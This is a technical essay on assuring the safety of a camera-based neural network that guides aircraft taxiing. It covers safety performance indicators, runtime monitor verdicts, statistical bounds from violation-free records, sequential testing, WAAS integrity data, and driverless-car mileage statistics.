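A live guard deals with one aircraft in one run. If violations keep occurring across a fleet, someone also has to check whether the argument for operating the fleet still holds. That argument is the safety case, a tree of claims in which evidence supports the lowest claims and each level supports the one above. The top claim is about the whole vehicle, such as that it is acceptably safe to taxi.

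UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, links this argument to operating data through safety performance indicators. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) describe an indicator as a metric and a threshold tied to one claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false. But a claim can also be false while its indicator stays within the threshold.

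*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* adds exposure, the amount of operation over which the metric applies. Its example for autonomous taxiing allows at most one departure from the side of the runway in a million taxi operations. A fleet performing 100 taxi operations a day would need 27 years to complete a million. UL 4600 requires indicators that can give early warning as well as those that count past events of this kind. *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) places such early-warning indicators on detailed claims far down the tree.

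An indicator for the network's cross-track estimates could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight at the surveyed airports, at most one run in 1,000 contains a cross-track estimate that is wrong by 1.0 m or more for three frames in a row |
| Metric | Number of runs in which the robustness of the rule over time is below −0.2 m |
| Threshold | At most 3 |
| Exposure | The latest 1,000 runs in daylight at those airports |

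The metric uses −0.2 m instead of zero so that uncertainty in the reference measurement can't cause a violation on its own. The threshold is 3 because chance alone can push the count above 1. If the true rate were exactly one run in 1,000, a block of 1,000 runs would contain two or more violations 26% of the time, but four or more only about 2% of the time. Four violations are therefore strong evidence against the claim, but not proof. Repeated checks on overlapping blocks would increase the chance of a false breach. Three violations in 1,000 runs would not breach the indicator, even though the observed rate would be three times the claimed one. A later section covers confidence bounds.

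A stricter claim would be that every estimate meets the local specification, as Theorem 4 requires. The first certain violation would refute that claim, and a network like TaxiNet would produce one almost immediately, because it breaks the rules in about a quarter of the test images taken right of centre and pointing right. A claim that allows some violations could stand for longer, but it would no longer imply safety through the theorem. The safety case would then need a separate argument that those violations are tolerable, such as one based on a tested live guard.

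Leaving out runs without a usable reference measurement simplifies the count. But if the receiver fails mostly beside buildings, and those buildings also cast shadows on the line, the indicator misses the runs in which the network is most likely to be wrong. The team should report the number of excluded runs next to the metric and set a limit on that number too.

### What has to follow a breach

Suppose the fourth violation arrives. The team now has to treat the claim as false, along with any higher claim that depends on it, until it has new evidence. Ratiu and colleagues set out the work that the standard then requires, which for the taxiing indicator comes to four tasks:

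1. Limit the risk straight away. Depending on how serious the breach is, the operator can reduce speed, exclude certain places or conditions, or ground the fleet.
2. Find the root cause of each violation. The log shows the images, the light and weather, and the software version. UL 4600 requires the team to link indicator data to the configuration that produced them, so that it doesn't blame a new network for an old one's errors.
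3. Change the system or the way it operates. The team might retrain the network on the missing conditions, retune the controller and derive the specification again, or keep the restriction permanently.
4. Update the safety case and its indicators, with evidence that the change worked.

NASA's analysis of the centre-line tracking system gives an example of the second and third tasks. The system's success rate in simulated taxis fell after 14:00. The developers had trained the network only on images from 9:00, and in the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. The monitor now permits operation only between 9:00 and 14:30. This restriction is quick and easy to apply, but it still allows operation in the half hour after 14:00, when performance had already begun to fall. Retraining with afternoon images could make the restriction unnecessary, but the team would have to collect those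 images and test the new network.

The easiest way to end a breach is to raise the threshold, which can be legitimate if a new analysis shows that larger errors are safe. Without that analysis, raising it is what *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* calls practical drift. Operators relax a safety margin to save time, for instance by allowing larger cross-track errors on a wide, dry runway. Nothing bad happens, so the relaxed margin becomes normal and they relax the next one. The aircraft appears as safe as before, but the risk is higher than the level the authorities approved.

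Ratiu and colleagues also point out that the response may come too late, and that a large safety case has more claims than a team can cover with indicators. They propose further indicators that monitor the indicators themselves. One of these detects a loss at the level of the whole vehicle that no lower-level indicator signaled beforehand. If an aircraft left the taxiway while the cross-track indicator was still within its threshold, the team would have to look for the cause in the controller, the specification, or a condition nobody had thought to measure.

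## How much a record without violations proves

If a monitor has checked 1,000 taxi runs and found no violation, the record can support a statistical claim that violations are rarer than a certain rate under the conditions of those runs. No finite record can prove that the network never breaks its local specification. The rate in that claim depends heavily on what the team counts, and counting frames instead of separate events can make it look more than a thousand times lower.

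### What a finite record can decide

In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) describes a monitor with three verdicts. It outputs "true" if the rule will hold however the run continues, "false" if the rule will fail however the run continues, and "?" otherwise.

"The network never breaks its local specification" is what logicians call a safety property. If a sequence violates such a property, some finite part of the sequence already shows the violation, and nothing later can undo it. One certain violation refutes the claim permanently, even if 10,000 clean runs follow. A clean record leaves the verdict inconclusive ("?"), because the next estimate could be a violation. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) notes that a monitor for such a property can report only negative or inconclusive verdicts, and *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) describes the same limit for programs in general.

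Bollig calls a rule monitorable if, at every point, some continuation would lead to a definite verdict. Safety properties are monitorable because they can always still fail, so calling a rule monitorable doesn't mean that a monitor will ever confirm it. The rule "after an error, the network eventually gives a correct estimate" is not monitorable, because any finite record is compatible with both later recovery and no recovery. With a deadline, such as 0.2 seconds, the rule becomes a safety property, and a record can at least refute it. Every rule about recovery should therefore have a time limit.

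Some rules take more than one run to refute. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (2023) therefore extends monitoring to several runs of the same system. An example is the rule that the network gives the same estimate at the same spot in any light. Refuting it would take at least two runs, such as one at noon and one at dusk.

A monitor can output "true" for a "never" rule only if it has a model of the system that rules out any later violation, and nobody has such a model of a camera network. In one of Bollig's examples, a system eventually produces either an error or a second signal, but never both, so the monitor can output "true" once the second signal appears.

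If every frame of a finished taxi has a verdict and none is a violation, we know that the run contained no violation. Whether runs that nobody has observed would contain one is uncertain, and we need statistics to estimate how likely that is.

### The bound from a clean record

Let p be the chance that a run contains at least one violation. If p is the same for every run and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject every value of p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value that remains solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the bound is:

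p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30 runs. For 1,000 clean runs, the exact formula gives 0.299% and the approximation 0.3%, or about one run in 334. A fleet needs 2,995 clean runs to support the claim in the indicator described earlier, that at most one run in 1,000 is bad. That takes about a month at 100 taxis a day.

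The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of records of this length would be clean. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. That probability also depends on what the team believed beforehand, which Bayesian statistics includes in the calculation. If the team considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before the first run, the Bayesian bound after n clean runs is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)). This lowers the bound from 22.1% to 20.6% for 12 runs and barely changes it for 1,000. Peper and colleagues use an ordinary confidence level for the model they build from data and a Bayesian probability for their check of a new environment.

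The bound applies to the mix of conditions in the record, and other airports or weather need further evidence.

### When the record contains violations

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which two statisticians published in 1934, extends the same reasoning to k violations in n runs. Its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer violations would have a 2.5% chance:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

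C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The lower limit is the rate at which k or more violations would have a 2.5% chance. The interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of records, whatever that rate is.

Three violations in 1,000 runs give an observed rate of 0.3%, with a confidence interval from 0.06% to 0.87%. The interval includes the claimed rate of 0.1%, so the record doesn't refute the claim. But it doesn't support the claim either, because the interval also includes rates more than eight times as high. An indicator that stays within its threshold of three violations is therefore weak evidence that its claim is true.

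For a record without violations, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. This is higher than 3/n because half of the interval's 5% error probability is assigned to the lower limit. A team that only needs to show that the rate is low can assign the whole 5% to the upper limit, but it should state which version it used.

### Thirty-six thousand frames or twelve excursions

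An hour of taxiing, such as 20 taxis of three minutes each, gives 36,000 frames at ten frames a second. If no frame has a violation and the team treats the frames as independent trials, the bound on the violation rate is 0.0083%, or about one frame in 12,000.

Most of those frames show an aircraft near the centre-line, where the TaxiNet rules permit almost any estimate. Suppose only 180 frames show the aircraft right of centre and pointing right, which is state (2,2), where TaxiNet breaks the rule most often. The bound for that state is then 1.7%.

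Consecutive frames are also far from independent, because a shadow that spoils one estimate will probably spoil the next. If the 180 frames come from 12 separate excursions of 1.5 seconds each, the record may contain only 12 independent trials. The same clean hour then supports four very different bounds:

| What the team counts | Number | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| All frames | 36,000 | 0.008% of frames |
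| Frames at (2,2) | 180 | 1.7% of frames in that state |
| Runs | 20 | 14% of runs |
| Excursions to (2,2) | 12 | 22% of excursions |

The frame count can be misleading when errors last across frames. Suppose a network is wrong in 5% of frames at (2,2), three times the 1.7% bound. If errors in different frames were unrelated, about one record in 10,000 would have 180 clean frames by luck. If the average error rate were the same but an error continued into the next frame 80% of the time, as in the earlier example of lasting errors, about one record in 11 would.

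A clean record can't show how violations cluster, because it contains none. The team could study how long smaller errors last, but large errors may behave differently. Treating each excursion as one trial avoids this problem but gives a much higher bound. That bound, 22%, only just excludes a network as poor as TaxiNet at (2,2), where 26% of estimates were forbidden. If those estimates came from excursions that were wrong from beginning to end, about 3% of 12-excursion records would still be clean.

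Even 12 may overstate the number of independent trials. If all the excursions happened in three taxis on one sunny afternoon, they shared the same light and perhaps the same shadow. With three independent trials, the bound is 63%. Peper and colleagues derive a guarantee that assumes independently sampled trajectories, meaning whole executions of the system, so it doesn't count frames as separate trials.

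The unit to count depends on the claim. Runs are the unit for a claim such as "at most one run in 1,000", but a claim about one true state requires counting excursions to that state, and the team must define in writing where an excursion begins and ends. With a class boundary at 2.7 m and a reference uncertainty of 0.2 m, an excursion could begin when the reference measurement rises above 2.9 m and end when it falls below 2.5 m. With a single limit at 2.7 m, noise in the reference measurement could split one excursion into several and make the record look larger than it is.

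Counting by true state also shows where more data would help. Bounding the violation rate at 1% per excursion to (2,2) takes 299 excursions without a violation, or about 25 hours of ordinary taxiing at 12 excursions an hour. The crew can collect them faster by starting the aircraft in that state on purpose, but they still need ordinary runs to estimate how often the state occurs. In the example, 20 ordinary runs had 12 excursions, or 0.6 per run. If that is the true average and at most 1% of excursions contain a violation, this state adds at most about 0.6 percentage points to the violation rate per run.

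A team that gives a separate 95% bound for each of the seven TaxiNet states has up to a 35% chance that at least one bound is wrong. To be 95% confident in all seven together, it can allow each bound a 0.05/7 chance of being wrong. This raises each bound from about 3/n to about 4.9/n, and from 22% to 34% for 12 excursions.

### Why a record can look too clean

Missing verdicts can matter more than the size of the record. Suppose 960 of 1,000 runs are clean and the receiver lost its signal for part of each of the other 40. The team could drop those 40 and report a bound of 0.31%, but if all 40 contained a violation, the bound would be about 5%. The higher bound is realistic if, as in the earlier example, the same buildings block the signal and shade the line. A second instrument that covers those places would narrow the range between the two bounds, whereas more runs with the same receiver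 would not, because they would have the same gaps.

Interventions keep the hardest states out of the record. A safety driver, or a safety pilot in an aircraft, takes over when the vehicle seems to be going wrong. If the pilot always takes over once the aircraft is 2.5 m from the line, it will almost never reach (2,2), which begins at 2.7 m. The record then reflects the combined performance of the network and the pilot. Dropping the interrupted runs makes the record more misleading, because those are the runs in which someone saw a problem. If 15 of 1,000 runs end in a takeover and the rest are clean, counting each takeover as a violation gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the violation rate, while dropping those 15 runs gives 0.3%.

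A monitor can recover some of this evidence by continuing to record after the takeover. The network still produces estimates while the pilot steers, and the local specification applies to them in the same way. The images may differ from those the network would have received without the takeover, since the pilot probably steers back more quickly.

A team can also fit a specification too closely to the record. Suppose the largest sideways error in 100 runs is 1.3 m, and the team then sets the limit at 1.3 m. This choice guarantees that the record has no violations. The 3% bound still holds, because the chance that a new run's error exceeds the largest of 100 earlier errors follows the same formula. But the limit no longer comes from the safety proof.

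The statistics also fail if the team can adjust several things at once. Suppose it tries 20 versions of a rule, varying the time windows and class boundaries, and each has a true violation rate of 3%. Each version then has a 5% chance of a clean record over 100 runs. If the versions failed independently, there would be a 62% chance that at least one looked clean. Similar versions tend to fail together, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%. The same problem arises when engineers retrain a network on its recorded violations and then replay those recordings as a test. In both cases, the team should finalize the specification and the network before collecting new runs.

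### Checking the record every day

The bounds so far assume that the team chose the number of runs in advance. In practice, people look at the record every day and decide whether to continue. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) illustrates the problem using random data with no real effect. Repeating a standard statistical test after every new observation pushes the rate of false findings above the test's stated level.

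When a test allows no violations, the team can check results along the way without raising the chance of a false success, as long as it stops at the planned number of runs or at the first violation. Extending the test after a violation does raise that chance. Suppose the true rate is exactly one violation in 1,000 runs and the team wants to show that it is lower. If the team sees no violations in 2,995 runs, it declares success, which happens by luck 5% of the time. Otherwise it continues to 4,742 runs, where a fixed-size test would allow one violation. This raises the chance of a false success to 7.6%. Extending the test again to 6,294 runs, with two violations allowed, raises it to 9.4%.

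A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, that are all correct together with the stated probability. The team can then look at any time and stop for any reason. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which evaluates explanations of how neural networks work internally, describes a simple construction. After n observations, the interval extends on each side of the observed rate by:

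bₙ = √( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n ), with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

Here δ is the total permitted chance of error, such as 5%, and δₙ is the part that the interval at n uses. These parts add up to δ over all n.

This construction works poorly for rare events. After 1,000 clean runs, its upper limit on the violation rate is 9.5%, compared with 0.3% when the number of runs is fixed in advance. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 19 million clean runs. The limit is this loose because the formula always allows for the variation at rates near 50%, where results differ most from one record to the next, even though results vary much less when violations are rare.

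An e-process suits rare violations better. It is a running score that seldom gets large if a particular hypothesis is true. To show that fewer than one run in 1,000 contains a violation, the team tries to reject the hypothesis that the chance is at least 0.001 in every run. The score starts at 1. After each run, the team multiplies it by the likelihood of the result at a lower rate, say 0.00025, divided by its likelihood at 0.001:

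- clean run: 0.99975/0.999, or about 1.00075
- run with a violation: 0.00025/0.001, or 0.25

If the true rate is 0.001, the average factor is 0.999 × 0.99975/0.999 + 0.001 × 0.25, which is exactly 1. At higher rates, it is below 1. The score therefore does not grow on average while the hypothesis is true, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can update the score after every run and claim success with 95% confidence as soon as it reaches 20.

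| Violations so far | Runs needed, number fixed in advance | Runs needed, checked after every run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 3,992 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 5,841 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 7,689 |
| 3 | 7,752 | 9,537 |

Being able to check the results at any time requires about 22% to 33% more runs. The team has to choose the lower rate of 0.00025 before the first run. With a lower rate of zero, 2,995 runs without a violation would be enough, but a single violation would set the score to zero permanently.

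Researchers use the same tools to detect when a deployed model gets worse. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) tests whether a chosen measure of error has risen significantly, and it ignores harmless changes in the data. Snow beside a taxiway, for instance, changes every image but may not make the estimates worse. The method allows continuous monitoring without raising the false alarm rate. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) applies the approach to models that predict whether borrowers will default, and lists related monitors for calibration, fairness and forecast quality. One of them, Farran's PITMonitor, also estimates when the change happened, which would help engineers find the cause.

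These methods solve only the problem of repeated looks. A score updated after every frame would still count one long shadow as many separate trials, and evaluators would still need a rule for handling runs without a verdict. Selective labelling causes another problem. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) notes that standard results for its kind of confidence sequence assume independent samples. Its sampling method breaks that assumption, so the paper uses a different mathematical argument. A team that sends mainly suspicious frames to human labellers would need a similar correction.

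### How satellite navigation supports one in ten million

Aviation already compares estimated positions with surveyed ones on a large scale. The US Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) broadcasts corrections to GPS, along with information about how far off the corrected position could be. From this, an aircraft calculates a protection level, a distance that should be larger than its position error. According to Walter, Enge and DeCleene (2012), in *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel*, the error may exceed the protection level in fewer than one in 10 million approaches. This requirement applies to every user under all foreseeable conditions, so good performance on calm days can't make up for failures during a solar storm.

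The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) covers 41 sites in North America from October to December 2025. Surveyors have measured the position of the receiver's antenna at each site. Once a second, software calculates a position and a protection level from the receiver's data and compares the actual error with the protection level. The FAA calls it hazardous misleading information if the error exceeds the protection level and WAAS doesn't correct this within 6.2 seconds. The FAA found no such events in the quarter and reports none since WAAS became available to the public in August 2000.

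The sample counts in the report add up to about 319 million seconds. Treating each second as independent gives a bound of about one in 100 million, which looks better than the requirement. But the requirement is per approach, and the FAA assumes approaches of 150 seconds when it calculates outage rates. The quarter contains 2.1 million periods of that length, which give a bound of 1.4 in a million, 14 times too high. (The FAA prints the requirement as "<10e-7", which would literally mean one in a million, but Walter, in *WAAS MOPS*, also gives 10⁻⁷.)

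Showing by counting alone that violations occur in fewer than one in 10 million approaches would take 30 million independent approaches without a violation. A single site would need 143 years to record that many, and 41 sites would need three and a half years if they were independent of each other. But the sites use the same satellites, and a solar storm can affect a whole continent, so they are not independent. On 12 and 13 November 2025, position errors rose at the same time in the contiguous United States, Alaska, Canada and Mexico. If each day counts as one trial, the record of about 9,250 days without a violation since August 2000 gives an upper bound of roughly one day with a violation in 3,000.

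The FAA therefore needed another kind of argument, which took time to find. Aviation Today (2002) reports that US government auditors had found that the contractor, Raytheon, had an inadequate approach to proving that the system met the requirement. A 2000 article by the pilots' association AOPA quoted a call for a balance of "mathematical analysis and operational experience". The FAA set up a panel of outside experts to work on the problem.

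The resulting argument depends on error models. As GPS World explains, WAAS identifies measurements that aircraft shouldn't use and, for each of the others, broadcasts a standard deviation large enough to bound its errors. The aircraft combines these standard deviations into a protection level for a chosen probability. In the FAA's analysis, the vertical protection level equals 5.33 standard deviations, which a normally distributed error exceeds about one time in 10 million.

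The measurements test the model only for errors of the sizes that occurred. In the last quarter of 2025, while WAAS was accurate enough for approaches with vertical guidance, the vertical error never exceeded 32% of the protection level, or about 1.7 standard deviations. If the broadcast standard deviations described typical errors, nearly 9% of errors would have been larger than that. The broadcast values are therefore very cautious for ordinary conditions. The quarter's data can't show that they are also cautious at 5.33 standard deviations, the full protection level. That claim depends on the analysis of rare satellite faults and disturbances in the upper atmosphere.

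The FAA is also open about several of the distortions described above. It lists the number of days and samples for each site, so a reader can see that Elko, Nevada, has data for only 48 of 92 days. It keeps three sites with poor receivers in the results and explains why they stand out. It compares the surveyed antenna positions with results from two other positioning services. When the upper atmosphere is disturbed, WAAS raises its error bounds and approach service may become unavailable. The FAA reports this lost availability separately from safety.

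Other authorities publish similar records. The *Monthly Performance Report* (2026) from EGNOS, Europe's counterpart to WAAS, gives results for July 2026 at stations across Europe. GMV's *Integrity and Continuity Analysis for GPS* (2026), produced for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, compares GPS performance from April to June 2026 with international requirements.

A team with a camera network can copy the measurements, but it has little to use in place of the error model. Engineers can list the ways a satellite clock or signal goes wrong and analyse each one, but nobody has a comparable list for a neural network. A normal distribution fitted to TaxiNet's everyday errors would give a probability for a 10 m error. That probability would mean little if such errors came from a kind of shadow missing from the data. Until someone can justify a model for those cases, the only evidence for a low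 violation rate is what the team can count in independent runs.

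## What the local specification adds to an accident-free record

A team could skip the local specification and count accidents. That requires no reference sensor, model of the aircraft or list of permitted estimates, and it measures the harm that people care about. If the team records no accidents and no estimates outside the permitted list, having checked every estimate does not lower the bound on the accident rate. But checking can help the team discover a fault sooner, apply its measurements to a changed system, and tell a perception fault from a steering fault. Each of these benefits holds only under certain conditions.

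### How far a vehicle has to drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the formula for clean records to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating every mile as a trial, they calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

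That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars are about as deadly as human drivers, estimating their fatality rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. If they are 20% safer, it takes 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer at all, and if they are 5% safer, it takes 215 billion. More frequent harms take far less driving to assess. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to gauge the safety of these cars accurately until a great many are on the road.

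Aircraft software has stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a target failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight. A system that only just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours, which is more than a million years. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

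They also asked whether the trend during debugging could replace the missing hours. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. A team that keeps retraining a network has the same problem. Each version may be better than the one before, but the trend is poor evidence for a failure rate far below anything the team has measured.

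*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) likewise concludes that requirements for critical software often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

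The taxiing target of at most one departure from the side of the runway per million operations falls between the two cases. Showing that the target is met takes 3 million operations without a departure, or 82 years at 100 a day.

### What driverless miles now show

Fleets have grown a great deal since 2016. Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities, and finds 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The published figures imply that Waymo had about 3 of these serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With 3 observed crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number extends to 8.8, far below 58, so chance does not explain the difference. An accident record can therefore settle an important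 question when the harm is common enough and the difference is large.

Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't list fatal crashes separately. Its total is close to 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a record without deaths and uses a national rate that includes motorways. Waymo now drives millions of miles a week. If that were 5 million, it would take 42 years to drive the 11 billion miles needed to prove a 20% improvement.

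These are the company's own figures. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute found that the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own page reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two results cover different periods and different kinds of crash, so both can be correct, but they show how much an accident rate depends on what the analyst counts. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also consider the record limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

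Waymo also pools the miles of all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few for each. The result is an average over several years, and the version on the road today may be better or worse than that average. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and uses the crash data only as a check afterwards.

### Why counting frames doesn't lower the bound

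A record of estimates contains far more data than a record of accidents, so it is tempting to expect a much lower bound from it. Suppose a team completes N runs of T frames each and finds no violation. If the frames are independent, the 3/n rule gives a violation rate of at most 3/(NT) per frame. The chance that a run contains a violation is at most T times as high:

T × 3/(NT) = 3/N

With 1,000 taxis of 1,800 frames each, the bound is one violation in 600,000 frames, or 0.3% per taxi. A team that recorded only that all 1,000 aircraft stayed on the taxiway would get the same 0.3% bound on the chance that an aircraft leaves it during a taxi.

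Butler and Finelli use this conversion in the other direction. With ten inputs a second, a 10-hour flight has 360,000 inputs, and their target of one failure in a billion flights becomes 2.8 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. Counting inputs gives 360,000 times as many trials but also makes the target 360,000 times stricter, so the test takes just as long.

If the frames are not independent, the per-frame bound is wrong, and the bound has to be based on the number of runs. Either way, counting accidents gives a bound of 3/N without a theorem, a reference sensor or a guard band.

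The team can tighten the upper bound on the accident rate only if it also knows how often a violation leads to an accident. If at most 1 in 100 runs with a violation ends off the taxiway, and no run without a violation does, the bound falls from 0.3% to 0.003%. But the team can't estimate that 1 in 100 from a record without violations, so it has to use simulation or data from an earlier network that did violate the specification.

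### Finding a bad network sooner

When the network is not good enough, checking its estimates can reveal the problem much sooner than waiting for an aircraft to leave the taxiway. Suppose 1% of runs contain a violation, and 1 in 100 of those runs ends off the taxiway. A team that checks estimates has a 95% chance of seeing its first violation within about 300 runs, while a team that waits for an aircraft to leave the taxiway needs about 30,000 runs for the same chance of seeing that happen. At 100 runs a day, that is three days compared with ten months, and the first team can get its evidence without an aircraft leaving the taxiway.

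The advantage is just as large for comparing two networks. Kalra and Paddock calculate the amount of operation needed to show that a rate λ₁ is lower than a known rate λ₀, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success:

n = λ₁ × (2.49 / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

If a new network reduces the share of runs with violations from 1% to 0.8%, the team needs about 12,400 runs to detect the improvement, or four months at 100 runs a day. Detecting the same 20% improvement in departures, from 0.01% to 0.008%, takes 1.24 million runs, or 34 years. A team that releases a new network every few months can therefore measure an improvement of this size in violations but not in departures.

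Undecided frames reduce this advantage somewhat. If the monitor can't give a verdict in 30% of the runs that contain a violation, finding the first clear violation takes up to about 430 runs instead of 300.

A more serious condition is that the violations must be related to the accidents. Suppose nine in ten violations come from shadows on a straight stretch with plenty of room, while the departures from the taxiway come from worn paint at one curve. Retraining on shadows would cut the violation rate by 90% and prevent no departures. The team should therefore give more weight to violations near the edge of the safe region, and use simulation to estimate how often each kind of violation would lead to a departure.

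### Using the measurements again

An accident rate applies to one combination of network, controller, aircraft and route. If any of them changes, the old rate is weak evidence about the new combination. The network's errors in each true state are easier to transfer, because they describe only the network and camera.

Păsăreanu and colleagues put TaxiNet's measured error probabilities into a model of the controller and aircraft, then used the PRISM model checker to calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. The calculation for 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds. The team only has to change one number in the model to study longer runs.

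The same numbers can reveal a bad controller before anyone drives with it. When the aircraft points straight along the centre-line, TaxiNet estimates about 30% of the time that the aircraft points left, and the controller turns right needlessly. An engineer might try to prevent these turns by making the controller go straight whenever the estimate is (1,1), which means on the centre-line and pointing left. With perfect perception, the model aircraft still returns to the centre-line from each of the seven reachable states, so the new controller passes the check that Păsăreanu and colleagues run first.

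The new controller is dangerous with TaxiNet's errors. At (0,1), left of centre and pointing left, the network usually estimates (1,1). The old controller turned right on this estimate, which did no harm, but the new one goes straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The share of forbidden estimates at (0,1) rises from about 3% to about two thirds. To find this out, the engineer has to derive the permitted estimates again for the new controller but needs no new images. A long accident-free record with the old controller would not have revealed this danger.

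The calculation misses errors that persist from frame to frame, and it treats anything missing from the images as impossible. In the model with five position classes, 398 images show an aircraft on the far left, and TaxiNet never placed it on the right. The model gives this error a probability of zero, but 398 images are only enough to conclude that it is probably below 0.75%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals, but they left out the transitions that their data didn't contain, and their tool couldn't go beyond four steps within a two-hour time limit.

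### Failures that take several bad frames

Some systems fail only when several estimates in a row are wrong. A slow-turning aircraft with enough room may recover from one or two bad frames, so it has far fewer accidents than violations. The violations might then give the team evidence about accidents that it could never collect from accidents themselves.

Suppose one frame in 1,000 has a violation and the aircraft is in danger only after three in a row. If the frames are independent, the chance that three violations begin at a given frame is:

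0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = one in a billion

If each violation is followed by another half the time, it is:

0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 in 10,000

Both calculations use the same average violation rate, but their results differ by a factor of 250,000. In a three-minute taxi with 1,800 frames, such a series would occur in about one run in 560,000 with independent errors and about one run in five with the lasting errors.

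Butler and Finelli made a similar point about backup software. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, so that the correct versions can outvote a faulty one. If the versions fail independently, multiplying their failure rates gives a tiny number. But Butler and Finelli argue that the assumption of independence isn't self-evident and that no experiment can justify it at such low rates. The assumption is even weaker for consecutive frames, which come from the same camera, in the same light, half a metre apart.

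A monitor with a reference measurement can replace this assumption with data, which accident counts can't do because they don't record how long an error lasts. At one violation in 1,000 frames, 100 taxis produce about 180 violations, and the team can count how many were followed by another.

The team should record how long each error lasts, not just how often one bad frame follows another. Suppose an accident requires ten bad frames in a row. If each bad frame has an even chance of being followed by another, however long the error has already lasted, a run of ten begins at about 2 frames in a million. Now suppose that errors last either one frame or twenty, in proportions that still leave half of all bad frames followed by another. A run of ten then begins at about 290 frames in a million, or about 150 times as often. Measuring only how often one bad frame follows another would give the same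 result in both cases. Long runs matter most for safety, but they are also the rarest in the record, so estimates of their frequency will have the widest confidence intervals.

### Situations that no run visited

The proof behind the specification covers every situation in the model, including those that no aircraft has been in. In ten steps, a network with nine possible estimates can produce about 3.5 billion different sequences, too many for any test programme to try. The local specification replaces them with seven lists, one for each reachable state, which together forbid 24 of the 63 possible pairs of state and estimate. If none of these 24 pairs ever occurs, every sequence the network produces is safe in the model, by Theorem 4.

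The local specification gives a team a list of what it still has to test. If the aircraft was never right of the centerline and pointing right in 1,000 taxi runs, the team can see that it has no record for that state. It can fill the gap safely by towing the aircraft 6 m to the right of the centerline, turning it 20° towards the edge, and taking pictures at different times of day while it stands still. The reference measurement and the rules work as they do in a moving aircraft. A team that only counts accidents would have to let the aircraft roll from that position to see whether an accident follows.

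The proof covers every position and heading in the model, but not every image. Each position and heading still has to be tested in rain, low sun and any other condition that changes the image, and nobody can derive a list of those conditions from a model of steering.

### Telling a perception fault from other faults

Waymo counts every crash, whoever was at fault, and says fault is a legal question. This is a sensible way to measure the effect on road safety, but it helps engineers little in deciding what to fix. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. That category alone doesn't show which car was behind, or whether Waymo's perception, planning or braking contributed.

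Comparing perception's estimates with a reference measurement narrows the search for an accident's cause, because it shows whether perception violated its local specification. But a violation before an accident did not necessarily cause it. If one harmless run in five contains a violation, then about one in five accidents with an unrelated cause will contain one too. An engineer can test whether the violation mattered by simulating the run again with the correct estimate in place of the bad one. The violation was probably necessary for the accident if the simulated aircraft stays on the taxiway, and probably a coincidence if it still leaves.

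### The case for watching the whole vehicle

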